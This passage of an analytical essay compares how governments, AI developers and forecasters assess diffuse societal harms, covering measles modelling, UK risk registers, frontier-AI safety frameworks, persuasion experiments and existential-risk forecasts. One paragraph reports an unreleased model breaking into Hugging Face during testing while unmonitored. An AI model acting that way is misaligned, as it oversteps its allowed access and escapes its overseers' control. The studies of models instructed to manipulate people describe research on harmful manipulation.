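Outbreaks can lead more parents to vaccinate. Ljunggren and Steenhuysen report in *Canada loses measles elimination status after three decades* that after measles spread in Alberta, vaccinations there ran 50% above the previous year's level. Nathan Lo, one of the model's designers, told Savchuk that measles might return to the United States, frighten some families into vaccinating and then disappear again. This feedback limits the damage, unlike the feedback that drives a revolution. A forecaster would still need to know how many deaths it takes to change parents' minds, and whether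 they would stay convinced once the outbreak ended.

### What other social harms lack

The harm from measles is relatively easy to quantify because much of what determines it is biological. A vaccine that protects 97% of recipients will do so regardless of which party governs, although people's contacts affect how fast the virus spreads. Registries and case reports also record who was vaccinated, who fell ill and who died. Outbreaks are frequent enough for modellers to test their assumptions. The CDC counted 48 in 2025 and 43 new ones in 2026.

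Falling trust in the courts has no comparable damage function, because its effects depend on how politicians and their supporters respond, and no registry records the resulting harm. Political polarisation and the loss of a shared set of facts raise the same difficulties. Surveys can measure all three regularly, but a country may have only one or two crises from which to estimate how much damage these conditions do.

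The measles calculation also omits harms of this kind. A parent who stops trusting doctors may ignore an evacuation order too, and a count of measles deaths would not include the harm that distrust causes in other disasters.

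## What risk registers and AI safety frameworks leave out

Governments and companies have to decide which disasters to prepare for, including ones whose harm nobody can calculate. The UK government's National Risk Register covers acute risks, such as floods and biological attacks, which may call for an emergency response. A separate government analysis covers chronic risks, which erode the country's economy, community, way of life or security over a long period. The companies that build the most capable AI models make a similar choice when they decide which dangerous abilities to test for.

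### The UK's matrix

For each acute risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after discarding highly unlikely ones. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), they then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years, or within two for malicious acts such as terrorist attacks. They convert the percentage into a score, and each scoring band covers chances five times as high as the band below.

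| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 25% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 1 | below 0.2% |

Officials also score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including casualties, economic damage and disruption to essential services, but also public outrage and harm to the UK's international relations. Officials then combine the seven scores into one and plot the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact, with lines to show the uncertainty.

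A scale this coarse works well for reactor accidents because the long dispute about their true rate changes the score by only one point. Suppose a country has ten reactors. At the American engineers' average of one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one accident in five years is about 0.25%, which scores 2. At one per 2,000 reactor-years, close to the worldwide record, the chance is about 2.5%, which scores 3.

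The scale works much less well for democratic decline. If failure means a rating below 60 in Bright Line Watch's ratings of American democracy, the base rate was 11% a year, which implies a 44% chance over five years and a score of 5. If failure means a rating below 50, the rating has never fallen that low, and an analyst relying on the base rate would give a score of 1.

The register also leaves out a lot about acute risks, because the matrix plots each scenario as one point instead of showing Kaplan and Garrick's whole curve. If a risk has a heavy tail, the versions that officials discard as too unlikely may account for most of its expected harm.

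The two time periods can also distort comparisons. An attack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3. An accident with the same yearly risk has a nearly 10% chance of happening within five years, so it scores 4.

### Chronic risks without scores

The 2020 register included chronic risks. The 2023 edition left them out because the government had dropped them from its internal National Security Risk Assessment, which the register follows. They returned in July 2025 in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which lists 26, from antimicrobial resistance to skills shortages. It omits one assessment, on end-to-end encryption, which is still under review.

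The government says it adopted the new method because chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective. But it already had figures for some of them. In 2023 the Cabinet Office estimated that antimicrobial resistance caused 7,600 deaths a year in the UK and that serious and organised crime cost £37 billion a year or more. An analyst could use either figure directly in an expected-harm calculation. The likelihood score is the problem, because these harms are already happening and so have a 100% chance of happening within five years. Every risk of this kind would get a 5 for likelihood, so the score would not help readers compare them.

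Disinformation is on the same list, but nobody has a comparable annual toll for it, because its harm depends on what people do after they believe something false and what they would have believed otherwise. The two documents treat disinformation very differently from an acute risk such as coastal flooding.

| | Coastal flooding | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| What officials describe | A reasonable worst-case flood | The current situation and possible futures |
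| Likelihood | A percentage, converted to a score | No score |
| Harm | Scores on seven dimensions | Effects on other risks and systems |
| Main response | Emergency planning | Changes in strategy or policy |

Officials built the chronic assessments from published research, existing government scenarios and workshops about the future. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. (Climate change, for example, makes severe weather more likely.)

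The UK Government also suggests an exercise for organisations that want to use the analysis. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. A water company might pick disinformation and growing reliance on digital platforms, and imagine a false report of poisoned tap water that spreads faster than the company can deny it. The group chooses the scenario it would learn most from, then works out the consequences two to three, three to five and up to 20 years ahead. The water company's customers, for example, might learn to ignore false alarms and later ignore a real one. Finally, the group lists possible responses and chooses three priorities.

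This exercise can expose a weakness that a probability would not. The company might discover that it can reach customers only through the platforms spreading the rumour. But the group chooses the scenario for what it can teach, so the exercise doesn't show whether the company should spend more on preparing for rumours than for burst pipes. The scenario also has no probability attached, so no one can score it later. The government acknowledges that the analysis is not meant to predict the future.

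There are good reasons to keep the two lists apart. Emergency services need to know how many people a flood might displace, but they can do little about an ageing population. With separate lists, officials also don't have to invent a probability for disinformation, which would look as reliable on the matrix as the probability for a flood.

The disadvantage is that the lists share no scale. A Treasury official choosing between a sea wall and a programme against disinformation would find likelihood and impact scores for the flood but not for the disinformation, and might treat the missing scores as zeros. The boundary between the lists also depends on the kind of response a risk needs, so antimicrobial resistance is in the same group as disinformation, even though only antimicrobial resistance has a death toll.

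Fast cascades can be left off both the list of acute risks and the list of chronic ones. A false rumour that empties a bank in a day would be an acute emergency, but the conditions that let it spread are chronic. Officials could write and score a reasonable worst-case scenario for such a run, but it would not cover the slow loss of trust that might follow. The register already scores public outrage as a consequence of other disasters, so its method can handle mass behaviour that another event triggers.

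The 26 chronic risks include challenges to international institutions, but loss of trust in government, political polarisation and the weakening of British courts or elections have no entries of their own. A government may be poorly placed to assess the decay of its own institutions, since its ministers may be causing it or be accused of causing it. In his foreword, the minister Pat McFadden, whose party had been in opposition for the ten years before the pandemic, wrote that years of underinvestment in public services had made the damage from Covid-19 worse.

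### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The previous version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it, saying it did not fit the criteria for inclusion.

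There are five criteria. OpenAI did not explain which of them persuasion fails, so the verdicts in the last column are not the company's.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Partly |
| Severe | A plausible threat that would cause severe harm | Yes |
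| Net new | An outcome nobody could achieve with the tools of 2021 at the same scale or cost | Depends on who is using it |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Usually not |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion could cause that much harm by lowering vaccination. If AI systems persuaded enough American parents not to vaccinate their children that vaccination fell by 10%, the measles model implies about 30,000 extra deaths over 25 years. The definition sets no time limit, so these deaths would count. The loss of free elections would count only if someone converted it into deaths or dollars.

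Researchers can measure how much a conversation with an AI system changes people's opinions. The harm also depends on how many people have such conversations, how long the effect lasts and whether those people influence others. The Music Lab experiment showed how unpredictable social influence can be. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons are also indirect, because they check whether a model can help with the stages of making and releasing a pathogen but don't measure how many people would try. The harm from persuasion is harder to measure, but the difference is one of degree.

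Persuasion by AI can count as net new even though propaganda is ancient, because OpenAI's definition also covers outcomes that used to be too expensive or beyond the reach of the people who wanted them. Suppose a campaign wants a 20-minute conversation with each of ten million voters. Paying human canvassers €15 an hour would cost about €50 million. If a chatbot could do it for five cents a conversation, it would cost €500,000. In 2021, a large government could have afforded the canvassers but a small extremist group could not, so the outcome would be net new only for the group.

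The last criterion does the most to exclude diffuse harm. Institutional decay is almost never instantaneous, and nobody can be sure it is irremediable until attempts to reverse it have failed. An election won by manipulation might qualify, since the winner takes power quickly and a court may be unable to undo the result. But the deaths or economic damage could take years to appear.

OpenAI did not apply this criterion so strictly to AI self-improvement. It justified tracking that category by calling the risk "potentially irremediable" and its possible consequences hard to predict. Much the same could be said of a society that has lost its shared facts. Rapidly self-improving AI could, however, leave people very little time to respond, while a society can notice polarisation and try to reduce it. Still, if possible irreversible harm is enough to justify tracking self-improvement, OpenAI ought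 to explain why it isn't enough for the loss of shared facts.

OpenAI could also have made persuasion a "Research Category", a group it created for abilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promised to develop better tests for these abilities, and it moved nuclear and radiological threats there from the tracked list. It decided instead to handle persuasion outside the framework, by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. They probably do, but pandemics also need such solutions, and OpenAI still tests whether its models can help cause one.

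Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's new framework and its emphasis on emerging threats such as models that copy themselves. But the blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

### Google DeepMind's choice, and OpenAI's rewrite

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level". It kept this level in version 3.1, from April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that these levels mark the threats that need its strictest governance and mitigation, and that it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches them.

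The two companies had access to much the same published research on persuasion, so they seem to disagree mainly about what a framework is for. Testers can record whether a model reaches a capability level, but they can't get the probability or size of the resulting harm from that result. A Level 1 reactor assessment similarly stops at core damage. Reactor engineers can then use physics to help estimate how much radioactive material would escape, but someone assessing manipulation has to estimate how millions of people would respond to the model and to each other.

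OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported two events behind the decision, neither of which involved persuasion. An unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking.

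OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December 2026. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and the announcement still linked to the 2025 framework. It gave a second model the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI has changed its practices, however. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, tighter isolation of models during training, and monitoring of all internal use of models with access to tools.

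The break-in also showed how much a company can misjudge a danger that it tracks and tests for. According to Constantin, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because, as its chief scientist put it, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The mistake came to light because the attack had a date and a victim, and OpenAI announced the rewrite the following month. If a chatbot slowly made its users more distrustful of elections, there might never be an event that showed the company its framework had missed something.

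### Harmful manipulation under EU law

OpenAI's published risk assessments cover persuasion again because of European law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

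A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, summarises how the company meets the code and a Californian law. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company therefore assesses manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, but not in the Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own priorities.

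Even in the regulatory document, OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. It also divides the other three into tiers according to what a model can do, but has no tiers for manipulation. The early stage of the work can't fully explain their absence, since OpenAI set tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory.

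OpenAI argues that it can best deal with many of these risks by monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. This makes sense for influence operations. A model that writes persuasive political posts may be harmless when one person uses it, but a network of 5,000 fake accounts using it could be dangerous, and investigators can look for the network. Monitoring is less useful when no one is running a campaign and there is no network to find, for example if millions of ordinary conversations each make people slightly more suspicious of doctors.

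The one numerical example in OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is also better suited to accidents. The example is a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or at least $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. The 30,000 extra measles deaths would meet that threshold only if some outbreak killed more than 50 people and investigators could connect it to the model. Six hundred outbreaks with 50 deaths each would not meet it, although they would kill 30,000 people in total. OpenAI could still include such deaths because the definition covers other risks of severe harm, but the definition gives no figure for harm that builds up over many incidents.

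### One conversation or a whole population

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues pointed out that this probability can be tiny for one conversation but close to 1 over a year of conversations. The right unit for measuring the probability depends on the kind of harm.

If an AI model successfully helps even one person with a biological weapon, that may be enough to cause a disaster, so a regulator should ask for the chance that this happens at least once across all conversations.

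That figure is no use for persuasion. Suppose 20 million voters each discuss an election with a chatbot, and one in 1,000 switches from one candidate to the other as a result. The chance that a particular conversation changes a vote is 0.1%, and one changed vote does hardly any harm. The chance that at least one vote changes is practically 100%, which is equally uninformative. What matters is whether the total is large enough to change the result. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so in a simple two-candidate election the result changes if

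M < 2ns

where M is the margin without the chatbot, n is the number of voters who use it and s is the net share who switch towards the loser. Here 2ns is 40,000 votes. A candidate who would have won by 30,000 loses, and one who would have won by 500,000 still wins comfortably. As with measles, the same small change does very little harm on one side of a threshold and a great deal on the other.

The conversations also aren't independent. They all use the same model, so one update can tilt all of them at once, much as one tsunami disabled nearly all of Fukushima's generators. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of making the chatbot favour the weaker candidate enough to switch 20,000 voters to that candidate, and a 90% chance of having no effect. The expected number of switches is 2,000, but the actual number would be either 0 or 20,000. A company that judged the risk from the average would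 conclude that the chatbot threatened only elections with a margin below 4,000 votes, and would miss the 10% chance of overturning one with a margin of 30,000.

A population is therefore the better unit for measuring manipulation. It also fits the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a model's reach and to effects on society as a whole. But measuring this way requires information that no test of the model can provide. OpenAI could estimate s from experiments and n from its own records. Polls would give a rough estimate of M before the vote, but in a close election their margin of error could easily exceed the chatbot's effect.

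## AI persuasion and gradual loss of human influence: from experiments to forecasts

Researchers can directly measure how much one conversation with a chatbot changes one person's views, which partly determines whether a chatbot could change an election. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

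On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Someone who goes from 30 to 39 still disagrees, so this doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

Much of the persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to argue from evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. About 30% of the most persuasive versions' claims were wrong, compared with 16% on average. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

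### Debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

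| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

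In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least with £1 at stake.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect plausibly ranged from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

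A follow-up in the 2025 experiments found that roughly 40% of one model's effect on opinions remained after a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 0.01% of it would have remained after ten months, but the later study found that 14% did. The models and issues differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

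### Does manipulation add anything?

Google DeepMind's researchers tested manipulation, which they define as influence that bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. One group talked to a model, Gemini 3 Pro, that had instructions to push a particular view with tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A second group talked to the same model with the same goal but no instruction to manipulate. A third read cards with one-sided arguments. These are the shares of people who started on the opposite side and switched:

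| Topic | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and in 9% otherwise. But telling it to manipulate clearly affected switching only in the conversations about supplements, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change. A developer that counted manipulative replies would therefore learn little about how many people its model could persuade.

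Actions also changed less than opinions. After policy conversations with the manipulative model, 15% of people gave up part of their bonus for a political cause, compared with 12% of those who had read the cards. That difference could be due to chance.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that studies of one person talking to one model only partly address the manipulation of whole societies. King (2026) adds in the company's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

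### From one conversation to a whole country

Experiments pay people to listen, but a real campaign has to get their attention first. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. Including the cost of getting voters' attention, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, while getting millions of people to chat with its bot is hard. They concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. The study tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Better models would lower the cost per persuaded voter, but they wouldn't by themselves make voters more willing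 to chat.

As with the vaccine stories on Facebook, the total effect depends on how many people a campaign reaches and how far it moves each of them. If a campaign got a tenth of adults to hold one conversation each, and the 2026 results applied to them, average opinion would move by 1.3 points at first and about 0.2 points ten months later. A shift this small could decide a very close election, but it is far from a collapse of shared beliefs.

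The developer of a popular chatbot is in a stronger position than a campaign, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to such systems every week. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them. Frequent users might also hear the same case many times. If each monthly conversation added s points and a share r of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the total would approach

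s / (1 − r)

If one conversation a month shifts opinion by 5 points each time, the total shift levels off at about 8 points if 40% of it survives each month, and at 50 points if 90% does. Nobody knows which figure is closer for repeated conversations, because the experiments mostly measured the effect of a single conversation on each issue. Later conversations may also have less effect if people become bored or suspicious.

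Opponents will use AI too. If one side reaches 10% of adults and the other reaches 8% with equally persuasive models, the average shift of 1.3 points shrinks to about 0.3. A government that controlled which models its citizens could use would not face this competition.

The experiments also leave out social spread, which makes a change of belief a cascade. Suppose each person a chatbot persuades then persuades k others on average, and each of those does the same. If k is below 1, the total number persuaded is 1/(1 − k) times the number the chatbot persuaded directly, which is twice as many when k is 0.5 and ten times as many when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the belief keeps spreading until there are too few people left to persuade. An experiment that randomises separate individuals can't measure k. Private conversations may keep k low, because other people don't see a user change her mind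 while talking to a chatbot. The same privacy could let opinion shift a long way without anyone noticing, as happened in East Germany.

Even a large change in belief causes catastrophic harm only if institutions fail to contain it. A court may overturn the result of a corrupt election, or a health service may regain parents' trust. The persuasion experiments provide no evidence about how often such efforts succeed.

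Some researchers therefore think that public fears are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI would have little effect on the spread of misinformation. A small minority of people consume most of it, and they already have more than they can read, so producing more of it or making it more polished should change little. They also doubted that personalising messages would make them much more effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results support that doubt. Their argument about supply applies less well to a chatbot that people open for help with something else. It also mostly concerns false content, and the Facebook study of vaccine stories found that accurate but misleading content can do more damage than falsehoods.

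### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Other researchers worry more about slow damage that no single conversation or campaign would reveal. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the familiar "decisive" kind, a very powerful system causes an abrupt disaster. On her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs build up and interact, weakening institutions until a shock they could once have withstood causes a collapse.

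Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious shock such as a banking crisis or a disputed election hits a country once every ten years, and that healthy institutions fail in one shock out of 100 while weakened ones fail in one out of ten. Weakening the institutions then raises the yearly chance of collapse from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, even though shocks are no more frequent. After a collapse, investigators would probably blame the shock and overlook the years of weakening that came before it.

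The hypothesis is hard to test because it requires a critical threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting one to later work. Without a threshold, a year without a collapse could mean either that society is resilient or that damage is still building up. Societies also repair themselves, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than institutions recover, and nobody has measured either rate.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people, institutions will have less reason to respond to them, much as a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its taxpayers. People could lose their influence this way without a final shock or any AI system seeking power, if companies and ministries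 just keep replacing staff to keep up with their rivals. The losses also reinforce each other, since people who lose economic power have less influence over the laws that might restore it. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies.

One objection is that people could own the machines and live on the profits. But owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights, and the state might no longer depend on them. Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn them and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition can push everyone towards an outcome nobody wants, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Loyal AI systems might therefore not be enough, but they wouldn't necessarily fail. Governments do sometimes restrain competition,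 as they did with child labour, and good advice from AI systems might make it easier to agree on such limits.

Some aspects of gradual disempowerment can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues, for instance, suggest tracking AI's share of economic output. This would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't reliably track political influence, since people could lose half their wages and still have the vote, or officials could stop listening to them even if wages held steady.

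### Why slow harms attract less attention

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of AI use. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong, but over several months the assistant may make other explanations harder for her to consider.

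The gradual harms of AI persuasion are hard to assess for three reasons. First, a slow loss of independent judgement may leave no record, whereas a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected. Second, it is hard to tell what caused the harm. If a user becomes isolated, the assistant may have contributed, or she may have turned to it because she was already lonely. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to study, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide a group that is doing badly.

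A four-week randomised study of chatbot use illustrates the attribution problem. The type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned to people had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because researchers did not assign the amount of use, the study couldn't show that the extra use was the cause.

Li and colleagues do not claim that repeated use is harmful, or that slow harms are as severe as existential threats. They are right that a harm may exist even if it is hard to detect, but the difficulty is not evidence for it. They take most seriously the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They reply that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so a persistent personal adviser would need more than a tool for one isolated task. That seems a sensible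 rule for developers, but forecasters would still lack a base rate, because no society has yet relied on AI for a generation.

### A tournament about the end of the world

Without a base rate, researchers have asked people for their judgement. The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded good explanations as well as good forecasts.

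Ezra Karger and colleagues published these median forecasts for the period up to 2100 in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023):

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Each side has a plausible explanation for the other's error. People who already fear AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two, where forecasts of little change are usually right.

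The institute checked the short-range forecasts in 2025. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This is some evidence that the experts judged the speed of progress better. But people's accuracy on the short-range questions was not clearly related to their views on extinction, so the results can't show which group is right about extinction.

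The tournament's definition of a catastrophe matters as much here as the disagreement. An event counted only if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. If institutional decay caused 16 million extra deaths a year for 50 years, it would also kill 800 million people, but it would never count because no five-year period would contain more than 80 million of those deaths. A world in which everybody lived comfortably but nobody could ever again remove a government would not count either. The low figures in the table are therefore not evidence that institutional decay is unlikely.

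A smaller project at the institute found that a broader definition of the risk can greatly narrow disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and also included large falls in human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The difference between the groups shrank from a factor of more than 160 to a factor of 1.3, though the longer period may account for much of that and means that nobody alive today will see the forecast resolved.

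The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed specialists repeatedly since 2025. Early on, it asked them how important AI would be to society by 2040. The median expert expected AI to rank with the most important technologies of a century, such as electricity, and gave about a one-in-three chance that it would be at least as important as the printing press. These answers suggest that experts expect AI to change society a great deal, but not how much harm they expect, because a technology can also score highly on this scale by doing good.

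### Questions that resolve too late

A forecaster can't wait until 2100 to find out whether she was right. With a conditional tree, she looks for earlier events that would change her mind. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that by 2060, voters in most of today's democracies will no longer be able to remove their governments. She then considers whether, by 2030, a court will find that an AI-run campaign decided a national election. She puts the chance of that at 20%. If it happens, she will raise her long-range forecast to 15%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 2.5%:

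0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 5%

The answer in 2030 will either triple her estimate or halve it, so the question is worth asking. If the two possible estimates were 5.5% and 4.9%, she could leave the question out. The Forecasting Research Institute has built trees like this from interviews with experts on AI risk, and judged the resulting questions to be much more informative than typical questions on forecasting websites.

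The method makes disagreements easier to follow. If a sceptic would raise their forecast only from 1% to 1.2% after the same court ruling, the two forecasters learn that they disagree on what such a ruling would mean. But in 2030 others can score only the 20% forecast. The 15% and 2.5% forecasts remain untested until 2060, and the tree still needs a clear definition of the final outcome.

Reciprocal scoring provides feedback sooner. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each person's score depends on how close her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the others to think hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to try to do the same. Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues tested the method in 2021 on questions that resolved, and found that its forecasts were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring. The tournament used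 it for its long-range questions.

This scoring method works less well for someone who thinks everybody else is wrong. If she privately believes that a risk is 20% but expects the other group to say 2%, she can expect a penalty of (0.20 − 0.02)², or about 0.032, for answering honestly and none for repeating the expected consensus. This gives her a reason to falsify her opinion, as Kuran's citizens did. Two groups with the same blind spot would also get excellent scores, and shared blind spots are most likely on questions about unprecedented institutional change.

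### Borrowing from engineers and insurers

Other researchers want to build the overall estimate from estimates of individual paths to harm. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method engineers use to assess nuclear reactors. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace the paths by which each could harm society. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path against common reference scales and record their reasons.

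This makes it harder to overlook a hazard and easier for critics to find the step they dispute. But reactor engineers know how often pumps fail, while assessors of AI have few comparable figures. For persuasion, they could use experiments to estimate the effect of a conversation, but they would have to rely on judgement for exposure, repetition, social spread and how institutions respond.

Errors in those judgements multiply. If an assessor's estimates for five steps are each wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the final figure will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five estimates are too optimistic by that factor, the final figure will be wrong by a factor of 243. This is a real danger when one person supplies all five numbers, because the same view of how robust society is informs each of them.

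In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk of AI catastrophes, including those nobody has thought of yet. One group would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results into a distribution of losses, and the process would begin again. The numbers are meant to be useful whether or not anyone sells a policy. The writers and underwriters would work independently, so that people who have invented a frightening story don't also decide how probable it is.

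Writing detailed stories is a good way to fill part of the row that Kaplan and Garrick reserved for unknown scenarios. But people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, psychologists have found, even though each added detail can only make a story less probable. Underwriters might make the same mistake, especially when they have no past claims to check their estimates against.

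A bank run would be much easier to price than a gradual loss of voters' power over officials, because that loss has no specific date and no agreed value.

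## Comparing the two kinds of risk by expected harm

Suppose a government can afford to reduce the risk of either an explosion at a chemical plant or a mass refusal of medical care, but not both. The refusal would be a sociological cascade to which online rumours contribute, and the government wants to count only the deaths from it that the rumours would cause. All the numbers in this example are invented.

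| | Explosion | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
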